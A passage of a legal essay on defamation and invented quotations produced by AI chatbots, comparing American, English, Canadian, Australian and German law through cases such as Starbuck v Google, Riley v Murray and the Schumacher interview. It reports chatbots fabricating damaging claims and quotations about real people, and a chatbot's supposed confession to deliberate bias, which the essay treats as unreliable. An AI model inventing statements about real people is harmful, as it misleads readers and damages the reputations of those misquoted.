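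Google relied heavily on *Walters*, but Adams noted that Cason had decided that case after seeing the evidence. Adams did not yet know which warnings Google had shown to whom. She also noted that Delaware law, unlike Cason's approach as Google described it, does not require proof that the recipient believed the statement.

For the motion, the parties agreed that Starbuck was a public figure, so he had to allege actual malice. Everyone accepts that the relevant state of mind is that of people at Google, not the software.

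Starbuck also says the chatbot admitted to having a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked, and to giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck could hardly call the chatbot a habitual liar and then rely on its confession. Adams replied that she had to draw reasonable inferences in his favour, and that the chatbot might have been able to examine its own programming.

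This is poor evidence, because a language model can make up a confession about its design just as it can make up one about a treasurer's accounts. The precise figure doesn't make the confession more reliable. Google's records should show whether anything like it is true.

The more promising part is that Starbuck warned Google. He complained publicly on X in 2023 and 2024, and Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The 22 statements in his claim all came after those letters, between 14 August and 17 October. According to the ruling, Starbuck uses earlier statements by Bard, the chatbot that preceded Gemini, only as evidence that Google knew about the problem, although Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) presents the case as one about Bard.

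A warning can matter more for a chatbot than for a newspaper article, because a chatbot generates a new answer each time someone asks. Giving a false answer after a warning is therefore more like reprinting an article than refusing to correct one.

But Adams had not seen the letters to Google. She held only that they might have identified the same 22 statements and reached the people responsible, who might then have done nothing. If the letters complained that the chatbot had linked Starbuck to the Capitol riot, no one at Google would have learned from them that it would later invent a shooting. Delaware lets a claim proceed if success is reasonably conceivable, a lower standard than in federal court, so her ruling does little to show whether Starbuck will win.

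Keene's case also depends on warnings. He says he complained to Google in May and June 2025, and that it privately apologised for an "unknown error". Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that he has since added statements from as late as 28 September 2026 to his suit. Judge Thomas Durkin had treated him as a limited public figure who must prove actual malice. Google argued that its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, carry a notice that AI "may include mistakes". The parties disagreed about whether the notice had appeared, so Durkin left that question open.

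The summary in Keene's case contained something close to a false quotation. It said he was serving life without parole "according to Wikipedia", but his complaint says the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. The software had probably confused him with Larry Hall, the prisoner he befriended for the FBI, a story dramatized in the television series *Black Bird*.

*LTL LED* may pose the greatest legal risk to Google of these cases. The company, which trades as Wolf River Electric, says customers cancelled contracts after reading that the state had sued it for deceptive sales practices. Quinn Emanuel puts the cancelled business at hundreds of thousands of dollars and the damages claimed at $110 million to $210 million. Walters could show no losses. Google also showed the summary to the public, beside links that made it look reliable, although Wolf River says the linked pages did not support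 it. If the court treats Wolf River as a private claimant, the company may need to prove only negligence.

A German court has gone further than these American courts, ruling that Google is liable for false claims in AI Overviews. Google is contesting the decision, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026). German law protects personality rights as well as reputation, so an American judge might not reach the same result.

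### Does Section 230 protect AI companies?

Section 230 protects a service only from liability for information "provided by another information content provider". The law defines such a provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. Goldman's *Section 230 Preempts Predator Access Claims Against Apple, Snap, and Verizon* describes a case in which the court applied the immunity because a third party had created all the content at issue. If ChatGPT invents a quotation, it is hard to identify anyone except OpenAI as its provider.

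An AI company could argue that its model only reworks what other people wrote, in response to a user's question. Search engines have won with a similar argument. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Google search result ran together text from two neighbouring court cases, so Colin O'Kroley's name appeared just after the words "indecency with a child". He had no connection with that crime. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google, which had only shortened and displayed somebody else's text.

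Google's misleading excerpt used only words from the source, whereas a generated quotation may contain words that appear in no source. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested in a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that AI-generated text goes beyond choosing or digesting other people's content and so falls outside the immunity, but the Court did not decide the point.

The maker's argument for immunity should get weaker as the AI tool's output differs more from its source. The argument is fairly good if the tool copies a newspaper's false quotation exactly, since the newspaper provided the words, and very poor if the tool invents the quotation. A summary that changes the meaning of a real web page falls somewhere in between, and many of the lawsuits may involve such summaries.

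Courts have had little chance to decide whether Section 230 protects the makers of AI tools. Google did not include it in its three arguments against Starbuck, and OpenAI did not rely on it in asking the court to dismiss Walters's claim. Perhaps their lawyers doubted that the defense would work and did not want to set a bad precedent.

A newspaper might try to use Section 230 itself, because the law protects users of online services as well as providers. It could argue that the chatbot's maker provided the quotation and the newspaper only passed it on. This seems unlikely to succeed, because the reporter asked for the quotation, chose it and built an article around it, which makes the newspaper at least partly responsible for developing the information. The argument would also fail for the printed edition.

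Finally, in the treasurer's case, a second chatbot repeats the false confession printed in the newspaper to a donor, and it could keep doing so after the newspaper corrects the article. A lawyer writing in The Texas Lawbook asked Meta's Llama about an old case and got a summary with the same slant as the original news coverage. The second chatbot's maker could point to the newspaper as the source, so it would have a better claim to immunity than the maker of the chatbot that invented the confession.

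### Lawsuits over AI-written articles

People have sued over AI-written news as well as over chatbots' answers. In 2023, Microsoft's MSN news portal carried an article about an unnamed Irish broadcaster facing trial over alleged sexual misconduct. The picture showed Dave Fanning, a well-known broadcaster who had nothing to do with the case. The article came from BNN Breaking, a site that used AI to rewrite other outlets' news, as the New York Times reported in 2024. Fanning sued both BNN, the publisher, and Microsoft, the aggregator, in Ireland. There appears to be no judgment so far.

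The text of that article may have been accurate, since it named nobody, but the photograph identified the wrong man. In the United States, Microsoft could have argued that BNN had provided the whole article, as AOL argued about Drudge's column. Microsoft can't rely on that argument in Ireland, because Irish law has no equally broad immunity.

*When AI defames, is a human to blame?* (Satterfield, November 2026) describes a University of Tennessee coach's defamation case that tests how the law applies to AI-generated content. When a person has published the content, existing law largely settles who is liable, because using software to write an article does not make anyone else its publisher.

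### False summaries under a news outlet's name

AI tools sometimes introduce an error and attribute it to a news organisation that never published it. In December 2024, Apple's software combined several BBC News notifications into a summary that falsely said Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering an American health insurance executive, had shot himself. Another summary, of New York Times alerts, said Benjamin Netanyahu had been arrested, when the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant for his arrest. The BBC complained, and in January 2025 Apple suspended the summaries for news apps.

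The BBC would not have been liable to Mangione for the summary because it had not published those words. It could itself have argued that Apple had made it look like a careless broadcaster by showing readers a false report beside its name and logo, but it would have had difficulty proving serious damage from a few mistaken alerts.

The Indian news agency ANI made a similar complaint when it sued OpenAI in Delhi in November 2024. The case is known mainly as a copyright dispute, but ANI also objected that ChatGPT had credited it with fabricated material. According to Quinn Emanuel, this included a political figure's interview or podcast appearance that never took place. The politician could complain about the invented words, and ANI about the claim that it had published them. OpenAI disputes the Delhi court's jurisdiction.

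American publishers have tried trademark law instead. The New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and others argue that AI companies weaken publishers' brands by attaching their names to false content. For a newspaper, a trademark claim has an advantage over defamation because it focuses on the misuse of the name, so the newspaper doesn't have to show that the invented report made it look bad.

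## How would courts in England, Canada and Australia decide?

In the United States, a treasurer misquoted as saying "I hid the accounts" has to prove that the quotation was false and that the newspaper was at fault, but she would not have to prove either in England, Canada or Australia. Once she showed that the words were defamatory, the newspaper would have to prove that they were true or establish another defence. These countries also do not require politicians or celebrities to prove actual malice.

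### How an English judge fixes the meaning

An English libel case usually begins with an argument about what the published words mean. The judge decides on the single meaning an ordinary reasonable reader would take from them, regardless of what the publisher intended or whether real readers disagreed.

Judges often decide what a statement means long before the trial. Lord Justice Warby (2025) explained why in *John Alexander Melvin Hemming v Sonia Vanessa Poulton & Ors*, a former MP's libel case against a journalist. Usually the only relevant evidence of meaning is the statement itself, so a judge can decide quickly and cheaply, sometimes without a hearing. The decision binds the trial judge. It ends the claim if the words are not defamatory, and otherwise it establishes what the publisher would have to prove true.

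A judge would probably find two damaging claims in "I hid the accounts": that the treasurer concealed the charity's accounts, and that she admitted it. Under section 2 of the UK Parliament's *Defamation Act 2013*, a publisher has a defence if the damaging claim is substantially true. If there are several claims, the publisher can succeed by proving only some of them, provided the unproven claims do not seriously harm the claimant's reputation in light of the proven ones. A newspaper that could prove she hid the accounts would therefore probably win, even though she never said so. An editor should still correct the fabricated quotation.

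If she was telling the truth on the tape, the newspaper could prove only that she had missed a software fault. That would not prove concealment, so the defence would fail.

### Riley v Murray

The closest English case on false quotations involves a paraphrase on Twitter. In January 2019, the journalist Owen Jones tweeted about an egg thrown at a former leader of the far-right British National Party. His message was that people who don't want eggs thrown at them shouldn't be Nazis. On 3 March, a man hit Jeremy Corbyn, then the leader of the Labour Party, with an egg at a London mosque. Rachel Riley, a television presenter who had campaigned against antisemitism in Labour, shared Jones's tweet with the words "Good advice" and emojis of a rose (Labour's symbol) and an egg.

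Laura Murray, who worked for Corbyn, responded that evening. According to The JC, a Jewish newspaper, she wrote that Riley "tweets that Corbyn deserves to be violently attacked because he is a Nazi". She also called Riley dangerous and stupid. She did not include or link to Riley's tweet.

Riley sued Murray. In a preliminary ruling, Mr Justice Nicklin decided that Murray's tweet stated as fact that Riley had publicly said Corbyn deserved a violent attack. He treated "dangerous" and "stupid" as opinion based on that statement. After trial, Nicklin (2021) found for Riley in *Riley -v- Murray (No.2)*.

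He first had to decide whether the tweet had done enough damage. Under section 1 of the Act, a statement is defamatory only if publishing it "has caused or is likely to cause serious harm" to the claimant's reputation. The claimant has to prove this from the facts, including how readers reacted, and can't rely only on how bad the words sound. By midnight, three hours after Murray posted, her tweet had 661 retweets and 1,764 likes. On Facebook, people who saw it called for Riley to lose her job or go to prison. Nicklin had no difficulty finding serious harm.

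The defence of truth was harder because readers understood Riley's tweet in different ways. Some thought she was pointing out Jones's hypocrisy, while others thought she was calling Corbyn a Nazi who deserved to be egged. Murray argued that her own tweet was true if a section of Riley's readers had reasonably understood Riley's tweet as she had. Riley's lawyer wanted the judge to give Riley's tweet a single meaning, as he had done with Murray's.

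Nicklin rejected both arguments. He thought the important fact was that Riley's tweet was ambiguous, and Murray had given her readers only one interpretation, as if Riley had said it outright. He called this "at best half the story". If Murray had written that the tweet implied or could suggest that Corbyn deserved an attack, she might well have had a defence.

Murray also relied on section 4, which protects a statement on a matter of public interest if the publisher reasonably believed that publishing it was in the public interest. Nicklin accepted that the subject was of public interest and that Murray believed she was right to publish. But he found her belief unreasonable, mainly because she had left out the tweet she was describing. She left it out to avoid sending it more readers, and he did not consider that a good enough reason. Her defence of honest opinion failed because the opinion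 depended on a false account of what Riley had said.

The Court of Appeal upheld the decision in August 2022. The law firm Wiggin's *Court of Appeal upholds High Court decision* explains that Murray had accused Riley of making an express statement, so showing that Riley might have implied something similar did not make the accusation true. An AI summary can go wrong in the same way if, for example, a mayor hints that the county commissioners might be hiding something and the chatbot reports that she called them dishonest.

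Nicklin awarded Riley £10,000. He estimated that 10,000 to 15,000 people had seen Murray's tweet, not counting those who found it through Riley's own posts, and compared this to the print readership of a local newspaper. He also took into account that Riley's tweet was provocative and that she must have realised people could read it as an attack on Corbyn.

He also found that Murray had made an honest mistake, but she was still liable. The case shows that a misreport can be defamatory even when nobody meant to deceive.

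Riley would probably have lost in the United States. She was famous and had joined a public debate, so she would have had to prove that Murray acted with actual malice, and the judge believed Murray. Murray was also describing an ambiguous text in her own words, and American law gives writers more freedom to do that than to alter a quotation. In England, Murray pointed out that she had not claimed to quote Riley word for word, but that made no difference.

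### The treasurer in an English court

The treasurer would have a good chance of proving serious harm. People trust a treasurer with money, and the newspaper has printed her apparent confession to concealing what happened to it. A judge could infer serious harm from the gravity of the claim and the paper's local readership, even if no reader said they thought less of her.

She would find it much harder to prove serious harm if the newspaper had printed "We filed late, and I should have caught it," because she did accept blame for the delay. A judge might well decide that any harm was not serious unless the charity had dismissed her or donors had complained.

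The newspaper would probably rely on the public interest defence in section 4, since a charity's finances can easily be a matter of public interest. *Riley* does not quite settle whether the defence would succeed. Murray had seen Riley's tweet and knew that she was interpreting it, whereas a reporter who trusts a chatbot may not know that the quotation is false. But Nicklin cited an earlier Supreme Court ruling that the defence normally requires a publisher to have taken reasonable steps to satisfy itself that the allegation was true. A reporter who made no attempt to check the confession has not taken such steps.

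Section 4 requires judges to allow for editorial judgement, and they give editors some leeway over how to verify a story. That leeway is unlikely to cover a decision not to verify a confession at all. Nicklin gave little weight to Murray's failure to ask Riley for comment, because anyone could look up Riley's tweet. The treasurer's supposed confession was not on any public record, so phoning her was the obvious check.

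The defence could work if the reporter had a better source. Suppose a transcription tool added a made-up confession to the minutes of the charity's meeting, the charity published them, and the reporter copied the confession accurately. Relying on a charity's own minutes is usually reasonable, although a confession this surprising would still justify calling the charity to check.

### Canada and responsible communication

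Outside Quebec, which has its own civil law, a Canadian claimant has to prove only that the words would tend to lower her reputation in the eyes of a reasonable person, that they referred to her, and that the defendant communicated them to someone else. The court then presumes that the words were false and that they did damage. She does not have to show that the publisher was even careless.

Until 2009, a Canadian newspaper that could not prove the truth of a damaging factual claim usually had no defence. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Grant et al. v. Torstar Corp. et al* (2009) changed that. The Toronto Star had reported on the businessman Peter Grant's plan to expand his private golf course, which needed government approval. It quoted a neighbour who said that "everyone thinks it's a done deal because of Grant's influence" and who also mentioned Grant's ties to Mike Harris, then Ontario's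 premier. Grant sued, and a jury awarded him and his company $1,475,000.

That quotation was real, but Grant objected to what it suggested. Under Canadian law, as in the United States, repeating someone else's libel generally has the same legal consequences as originating it. The Supreme Court of Canada decided that the law left too little room for reporting on public affairs. It created a defence of responsible communication for publishers who write about a matter of public interest and diligently try to verify the allegation, and it upheld an appeal court's order for a new trial.

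Grant had argued that people sue for libel because a statement is false, and that the new defence would turn the trial into an argument about journalistic practice. This is a real drawback, since a claimant could show that she never said the words and still lose because the reporter had been careful. The Court replied that people in public life can expect responsible reporting but not perfection, because requiring perfection would lead publishers to keep quiet.

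The Court listed factors for judging diligence and said that they were guides with no fixed weight. A newspaper that printed the treasurer's confession straight from a chatbot would do badly on several of them:

- The more serious the allegation, the more checking the publisher should do. An accusation of concealing a charity's accounts calls for a lot, and the reporter did none.
- The less trustworthy the source, the greater the need for another one. The Court applied this to documents as well as people, so it would be difficult to exempt a chatbot, especially one that warns its users about mistakes.
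- The publisher should normally seek the claimant's side of the story. This factor matters most when asking would have made the report fairer and more accurate. Here, the treasurer could have told the reporter at once that she had never said it.
- Urgency can excuse a publisher, but the wish for a scoop can't. If a short delay would have exposed the error without making the story stale, this counts against the newspaper.

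The newspaper might have a stronger argument on the public importance of the story and its decision to include the confession, since the Court gives editors wide discretion there. But those factors are unlikely to make up for the complete lack of checking.

Canadian law also has a version of the neutral report defence, which covers fair reports of a public dispute. The report must attribute the statement to someone, indicate that the publisher has not verified it, and give both sides and the context. A fabricated quotation fits this defence no better than it fits the American one.

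Pierre Poilievre would be better off suing the New York Times in Canada than in the United States, because he would not have to prove actual malice. The Times would also have trouble showing diligence, since its reporter's tool had supplied a link to a video of the speech. But in either country he would have difficulty showing that the quotation would lower his reputation, and his claim would probably fail for that reason.

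One Canadian lawsuit could have tested how these rules apply to an AI company. In February 2026, the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario for $1.5 million, saying that an AI Overview in its search results had falsely described him as a convicted sex offender. Powless (2026) reports in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* that he ended the case with a notice dated 29 July, so it produced no judgment. Because the accusation was so serious, the main dispute would probably have been over whether Google was its publisher. If it was, showing that it had worked hard to reduce hallucinations would not have been enough by itself, because MacIsaac did not have to prove negligence. A similar showing was enough on one ground in Mark Walters's case against OpenAI.

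### Australia's newer rules

Each Australian state and territory has its own defamation legislation, based on an agreed model. The aims of Tasmania's *Defamation Act 2005* include uniformity and avoiding unreasonable limits on freedom of expression. Most states and territories have adopted two English-style changes since July 2021.

First, claimants must prove that they have suffered, or could suffer, serious harm, according to *Defamation Law*, a guide from Arts Law, an Australian legal service for artists. The reforms also abolished the defence of triviality, under which the publisher had to show that harm was unlikely.

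The second change is a public interest defence modelled on section 4 of the English Act. The publisher must prove that the subject was of public interest and that it reasonably believed publishing was in the public interest. Among other things, a court can consider the integrity of the publisher's sources, its efforts to get the other side of the story, and any other steps it took to verify the information. As in England, a publisher can also win by proving that the damaging claim is substantially true.

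The treasurer would probably win in Australia for the same reasons as in England. Her apparent confession would do serious harm, the newspaper could not prove that she had hidden anything, and it had done nothing to check. An Australian judge could find the reasoning in *Riley v Murray* persuasive because the two defences are so similar, but would not have to follow it.

### The four countries compared

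| | Who proves truth or falsity? | What fault matters? | What harm is needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Usually the claimant, who proves falsity | The claimant proves at least negligence, or actual malice if a public figure or official | Harm to reputation, with no general "serious harm" test |
| **England and Wales** | The publisher proves substantial truth | The claimant proves none; the publisher can show a reasonable belief that publication was in the public interest | Serious harm, actual or likely |
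| **Canada, outside Quebec** | The publisher proves substantial truth | The claimant proves none; the publisher can show diligence on a matter of public interest | Words that tend to lower reputation; the court presumes damage |
| **Australia, in most states and territories** | The publisher proves substantial truth | The claimant proves none; the publisher can show a reasonable belief that publication was in the public interest | Serious harm, actual or likely |

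The treasurer has a strong claim over "I hid the accounts" in all four countries, because publishing a confession without checking it is probably negligent even by American standards. A mayor misquoted in the same way would probably lose in the United States if the reporter had sincerely trusted the chatbot, but that sincerity alone would not protect the newspaper in England, Canada or Australia.

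For a mildly damaging quotation, Canada looks the most favourable to the person misquoted. In England or Australia, the treasurer might struggle to prove serious harm from "We filed late, and I should have caught it". A Canadian court would presume some damage if it found the words defamatory, though it might award her very little.

In England and Australia, companies generally also have to show serious financial loss. The English rule applies only to bodies that trade for profit, so a charity or a campaign group such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation could sue there over a quotation attributed to an invented employee without proving financial loss. It would still have to prove serious harm to its reputation.

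If the publisher is based outside the United Kingdom, section 9 of the 2013 Act prevents an English court from hearing a defamation case unless England and Wales is clearly the most appropriate place to sue. A mayor in Ohio whose local newspaper has a few online readers in London would almost certainly have to sue in the United States.

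## Can someone act over a false quotation that does not harm their reputation?

If a newspaper falsely quotes a mayor warmly thanking the volunteers at a pool, she has no defamation claim in the United States, England, Canada or Australia, because nobody thinks less of her. But the newspaper has still decided for her whether to thank them, and she may have had reasons for keeping quiet. Perhaps she was about to criticise how they ran the pool, or she avoids praising any local group in an election year.

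Many of the false quotations in AI-generated news probably do not harm the reputation of the person or organisation quoted. Richman links on Techdirt to articles that quoted invented staff of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, including one about an Alabama family whose son was missing in Japan and another about somebody's 3D model of a favourite character. A comment on either subject seems unlikely to damage a digital rights group's reputation.

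A press council can rule that such a quotation is inaccurate, but anyone who wants a court order needs a different kind of claim. German judges have developed the broadest claim of this kind.

### Soraya's invented interview

In April 1961, a German illustrated weekly ran a front-page interview with Princess Soraya, the former wife of the Shah of Iran, who was then living in Germany. A freelance journalist had made up the interview, including its revelations about her private life, and the publisher had not checked whether it had taken place. In July, another story about her in the magazine included a brief statement from Soraya that the interview had not taken place.

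She sued for violation of her "personality right" and won 15,000 marks. Before the Second World War she would probably have lost. The German Civil Code allows claims for injury to life, body, health, freedom, property or a similar right, and for decades judges had refused to count reputation or privacy as similar rights. They reversed this in the 1950s because the new constitution, the Basic Law, protected human dignity and the free development of personality.

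Compensation was a harder problem because the Code allowed money for non-financial harm only where a statute provided for it, and no statute did so for personality rights. The Federal Court of Justice, the highest civil court, still awarded it in 1958 to a well-known horseman whose picture had appeared in an advertisement for a sexual stimulant. It later limited such awards to cases where the injury was substantial and the defendant sufficiently at fault. One of the court's aims was to make it expensive to violate someone's rights for commercial gain.

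Soraya's opponents argued that the judges had usurped parliament's power and infringed the freedom of the press. The first objection was serious, because the word "only" was in the Code. The Federal Constitutional Court's *BVerfGE 34, 269* (1973) rejected both objections. It held that judges may sometimes find law outside the statutes, in the values of the constitutional order as a whole.

### A harmless remark about the economy

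Soraya's case involved her private life, so it did not settle whether someone can sue over an invented but harmless remark about public affairs. That question arose from the 1976 state election in Baden-Württemberg, where Erhard Eppler led the Social Democrats. The Christian Democrats gave their speakers a model speech claiming that Eppler and another politician wanted to test the economy's resilience. Eppler denied ever saying this, in those words or in substance, and asked for an injunction.

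The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 3 June 1980* (1980) accepted that the remark attributed to Eppler did not attack his honour or intrude on his private life. He couldn't rely directly on the right to one's own speech either. The court's *Order of the Second Senate of 31 January 1973* (1973) had used that right to let people decide who may record their words and who may hear the recording, whereas Eppler complained that he had never said the words.

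The judges decided that a false attribution can still violate the general right of personality if it impairs a person's "right to maintain a self-defined social image". People should generally be able to decide how they present themselves to others, including whether and how to share their own statements. The standard is how the person sees themselves. If the lower court had found that Eppler never made the remark, it could not have dismissed his claim on the ground that the remark seemed to fit his other statements, because it would then have been defining his image for him.

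In the United States, a publisher could argue that an invented remark reflected views the speaker had often expressed. The *Eppler* judgment leaves very little room for that defence. This matters for AI tools because the most convincing quotations they invent sound like the speaker.

Eppler still lost, because the lower court could not establish whether he had made the remark and he had to prove that he hadn't. The judges recognised that this is difficult, but thought it fair because the other side must specify when, how and to whom the speaker made the statement, and the speaker can then try to refute those details. The Christian Democrats had provided them. A newspaper whose only source was a chatbot might be unable to do so, unless the chatbot had also invented an occasion for the quotation.

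### Heinrich Böll and the rule on interpretation

On the same day, the court decided a case brought by the novelist Heinrich Böll. In November 1974, terrorists had murdered the president of Berlin's Court of Appeal. After a report on the state ceremony for his funeral, a television commentator blamed intellectuals for preparing the ground for violence. The commentator said Böll had called the constitutional state a "dungheap", had seen only "residues of rotting power, defended with ratlike rage", and had accused the state of pursuing terrorists "in a merciless hunt".

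Böll sued for 100,000 marks. An appeal court awarded him 40,000, but the Federal Court of Justice overturned the award. It thought a quotation of an ambiguous statement was accurate if it reflected a defensible interpretation by an average reader or listener. Böll had not called the state a dungheap, but the judges thought this misquotation added nothing to the damage done by the other two quotations, which they accepted.

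The Federal Constitutional Court's *Böll-decision* (1980) set that judgment aside. The court first distinguished opinions from quotations. A critic may say very harsh things about Böll, and the presumption is in favour of free speech. But a quotation presents a fact about him, and in effect makes him testify against himself. Wrong information does not help the public form opinions, so misquotation falls outside the constitutional protection for freedom of opinion.

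The judges agreed that an excessive duty of truth could cripple the media. They didn't think requiring accurate quotation was excessive, because quoting accurately isn't very difficult, and neither time pressure nor verification problems excuse a misquotation.

They also said that a critic who interprets an ambiguous remark must make clear that the interpretation is the critic's own. Suppose the mayor says, "We can't go on like this with the pool," which could mean closing it or repairing it. A reporter may write that she seemed to be hinting at closure. But if a chatbot turns her remark into "We have to close the pool" and the newspaper prints that as a quotation, it hides from readers that this is an interpretation.

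In Germany, a false attribution can be an injury in itself, whereas Masson, in the United States, and Rachel Riley, in England, had to show harm to their reputations. The German rule on quotation otherwise resembles Justice Kennedy's rejection of "rational interpretation" in *Masson*.

Böll's own case was more serious than the mayor's, since the commentary linked him to terrorism, but the judges sent it back rather than restore his 40,000 marks. They said that if the lower court found an infringement, it would also have to consider whether the interference or the fault was serious enough for compensation.

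### Where the German right stops

A paraphrase gives the writer more freedom, as coverage of a 2007 press conference shows. A former television newsreader said there that Germany needed to value mothers again, and that National Socialism and the protest movement of 1968 had abolished that esteem. She called Hitler a dangerous politician who had led the country to ruin, but then spoke of "what was good", naming values, children, mothers and families. The newspaper Hamburger Abendblatt reported her as saying that much in the Third Reich had been very bad, but some things very good, such as its appreciation of mothers.

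She sued, arguing that this misquoted her. Two courts in Cologne found her remarks ambiguous and ruled mostly in her favour, but the Federal Court of Justice found that the newspaper had given them their only possible meaning. In its *Nichtannahmebeschluss* (2012), the Federal Constitutional Court refused to hear her complaint, saying the newspaper was within its rights whether or not the remarks were ambiguous. The court reasoned that the passage was a pointed, ironic summary rather than a verbatim quotation, and that the article's heading called it a matter of opinion. Readers could tell from the mocking tone that this was the writer's interpretation.

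A chatbot's summary usually has no such tone. A newspaper that prints one as neutral news can rely less on this decision, even if it leaves out the quotation marks.

German law also offers remedies besides compensation. The legal scholar Friedrich Kübler (1999) lists a published reply, a retraction or correction, and an injunction, alongside damages for financial loss and, in serious cases, money for other harm. The mayor could reasonably ask for a correction or an injunction over the invented thanks, but she should not expect compensation.

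In May 2026, a Munich court applied the corporate form of the personality right to false statements in a search engine's AI-generated overviews (LG München I, 2026).

### The Schumacher settlement

The best-known AI case in this area, Die Aktuelle's "interview" with Michael Schumacher, resembles Soraya's case more than Eppler's. Schumacher's family keeps his medical condition private, so an invented account of his life concerned exactly what they were protecting. The magazine called the interview a world sensation on its April 2023 cover and also wrote that "it sounds deceptively real", according to theScore's *Schumacher's family wins case against publisher over fake AI interview*. Readers who did not reach the disclosure late in the article had at most a hint that the interview was fake.

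The publisher, Funke, apologised to the family within days and dismissed the editor, Anne Hoffmann. In May 2024, a family spokeswoman confirmed that Funke had settled, and Cyprus Mail's *Schumachers family win compensation for AI interview* (2024) put the compensation at 200,000 euros.

No court seems to have ruled on the family's claim, although some headlines said the family had won a case. Jedikovska explains in *German magazine in £170k payout over AI-generated Schumacher interview* that Funke settled after the family threatened legal action, and that the details emerged from Hoffmann's lawsuit over her dismissal. Hoffmann won that case in the Munich Labour Court. Funke had discussed ending its coverage of Schumacher in return for a smaller payment to the family, but nobody had told her. The judges thought she should have had clear instructions. Funke appealed.

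The settlement is a poor guide to how much compensation an ordinary invented quotation would bring. Funke had commercial reasons to settle, and the "interview" covered a famous man's health and was promoted on a front page designed to sell magazines.

### False light in the United States

American law has no general right against false attribution. The closest equivalent is false light, a privacy claim over a false portrayal that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. The publisher must have publicized the portrayal widely, and usually must have known it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The claim compensates for distress and humiliation, so the portrayal need not damage the person's reputation.

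Such a claim succeeded in *Cantrell v. Forest City Publishing* (1974). Joe Eszterhas's article described the widowed Margaret Cantrell's expression, though she had not been at home, and reported her as saying that people in town had offered the family money and that the family had refused it. Cantrell objected that the article, which dwelt on the family's poverty, had made them objects of pity and ridicule. Few readers would have thought her dishonest or immoral for being poor and grieving, but the Supreme Court restored the jury's verdict in her favour because there was enough evidence that Eszterhas had knowingly written falsehoods.

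A false light claim by the mayor would fail because no reasonable person would be highly offended to read that she had thanked volunteers. Scott Shambaugh would also struggle, because the invented quotations that Ars Technica attributed to him were sensible warnings about AI. A reporter who sincerely trusted a chatbot has a further defence wherever the claimant must prove recklessness. Some states, including Texas and Florida, do not recognise false light, partly because it overlaps with defamation and could discourage legitimate speech.

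Americans have occasionally won lawsuits over flattering fabrications. The baseball pitcher Warren Spahn sued over an admiring biography for young readers that was full of invented dialogue. New York's highest court upheld his claim in 1967 under a state law on using people's names for trade, after finding that the author knew the material was false. The claim would probably have failed if the falsehoods had been accidental.

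### Clint Eastwood's "exclusive interview"

False endorsement concerns a different falsehood, the suggestion that someone is associated with a product or approves of it. In December 1993, the National Enquirer's front page advertised an "Exclusive Interview" with the actor Clint Eastwood. In the article, he appeared to talk happily about his new baby, his partner and giving up violent roles. The least flattering detail was that he sometimes drank Scotch, though he told the jury he preferred beer and wine.

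Eastwood had never spoken to the Enquirer, and said the whole interview was made up. The tabloid had bought it from a freelance writer, Cameron Docherty, who said he had taped the conversation but erased the tapes. Eastwood sued under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, and under California's laws against using a person's name and identity without permission. The jury awarded him $150,000, and the trial judge added $653,156 in attorneys' fees.

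Writing for the Ninth Circuit in *Eastwood v. National Enquirer, Inc.*, Judge Alex Kozinski (1997) upheld the verdict, but not because the quotations were invented. He thought it more likely than not that the editors knew of the fabrication or had avoided finding out, but Eastwood needed clear and convincing evidence. The evidence fell short partly because two other publications had run similar material, apparently without complaint, and much of it matched what the Enquirer's editor knew about Eastwood.

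Eastwood won because the editors implied that he had talked to the Enquirer when they knew he had not, even if Docherty had interviewed him. They labelled the piece "exclusive", put an Enquirer editor's name on it and added phrases such as "said with a chuckle". Kozinski noted that "Eastwood has said" would have been less misleading than "Eastwood said", because it would not have suggested that he was talking to the article's supposed author.

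A reporter who copies a quotation from a chatbot and writes that the mayor "told the Chronicle" so may honestly believe the quotation is real, but knows that the interview never happened. The claim of an interview is therefore a knowing falsehood. The New York Times credited the invented Pierre Poilievre quotation to a speech, and Ars Technica cited Shambaugh's blog, so neither falsely claimed an interview.

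However, the case does not remove the need for harm. Half the award was for damage to Eastwood's reputation. The judges reasoned that fans might think he was a hypocrite for discussing his private life with a tabloid, or that he was washed up and needed the publicity. A false interview in a respected newspaper might not give either impression. The other half was for the Enquirer's unjust profits. A false interview with a celebrity on the front page can generate such profits, but a false quotation from a mayor on an inside page usually can't.

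### Is a false quotation inaccurate personal data?

Article 16 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask for inaccurate personal data about them to be corrected, and they don't have to show that the error harmed their reputation. Personal data means any information about an identifiable person, which would normally include a statement attributed to the mayor by name. Article 5 also requires organisations that process personal data to keep it accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify inaccurate data without delay.

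Article 85 of the GDPR complicates this, because it requires EU countries to make exemptions for journalism where these are necessary to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression. Without them, a politician could demand to see a reporter's files about her before publication. German states exempt the press from most of the regulation, including the accuracy principle, so the mayor would have to rely on her personality right there. Britain kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and a publisher there is exempt from a rule only if it reasonably believes that publication is in the public interest and that complying with the rule would be incompatible with journalism, which would be hard to argue about checking a quotation.

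The chatbot's maker has a weaker case for the exemption, because answering a user's question is not obviously journalism. The mayor might therefore have a better data protection claim against the maker than against the newspaper. However, while a newspaper can easily correct its website, a language model may not store the false sentence anywhere. It may generate that sentence once and a different one the next time, so it is not clear what a correction would involve.

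### Should people own their words?

The German courts treat a person's words as part of how they choose to appear in public, so inventing a quotation in which the mayor gives thanks would wrong her even if it won her votes. Under both the majority and the dissent in *Masson*, she could sue only if the quotation harmed her reputation. Justice Kennedy was also concerned about interviewers who work from notes.

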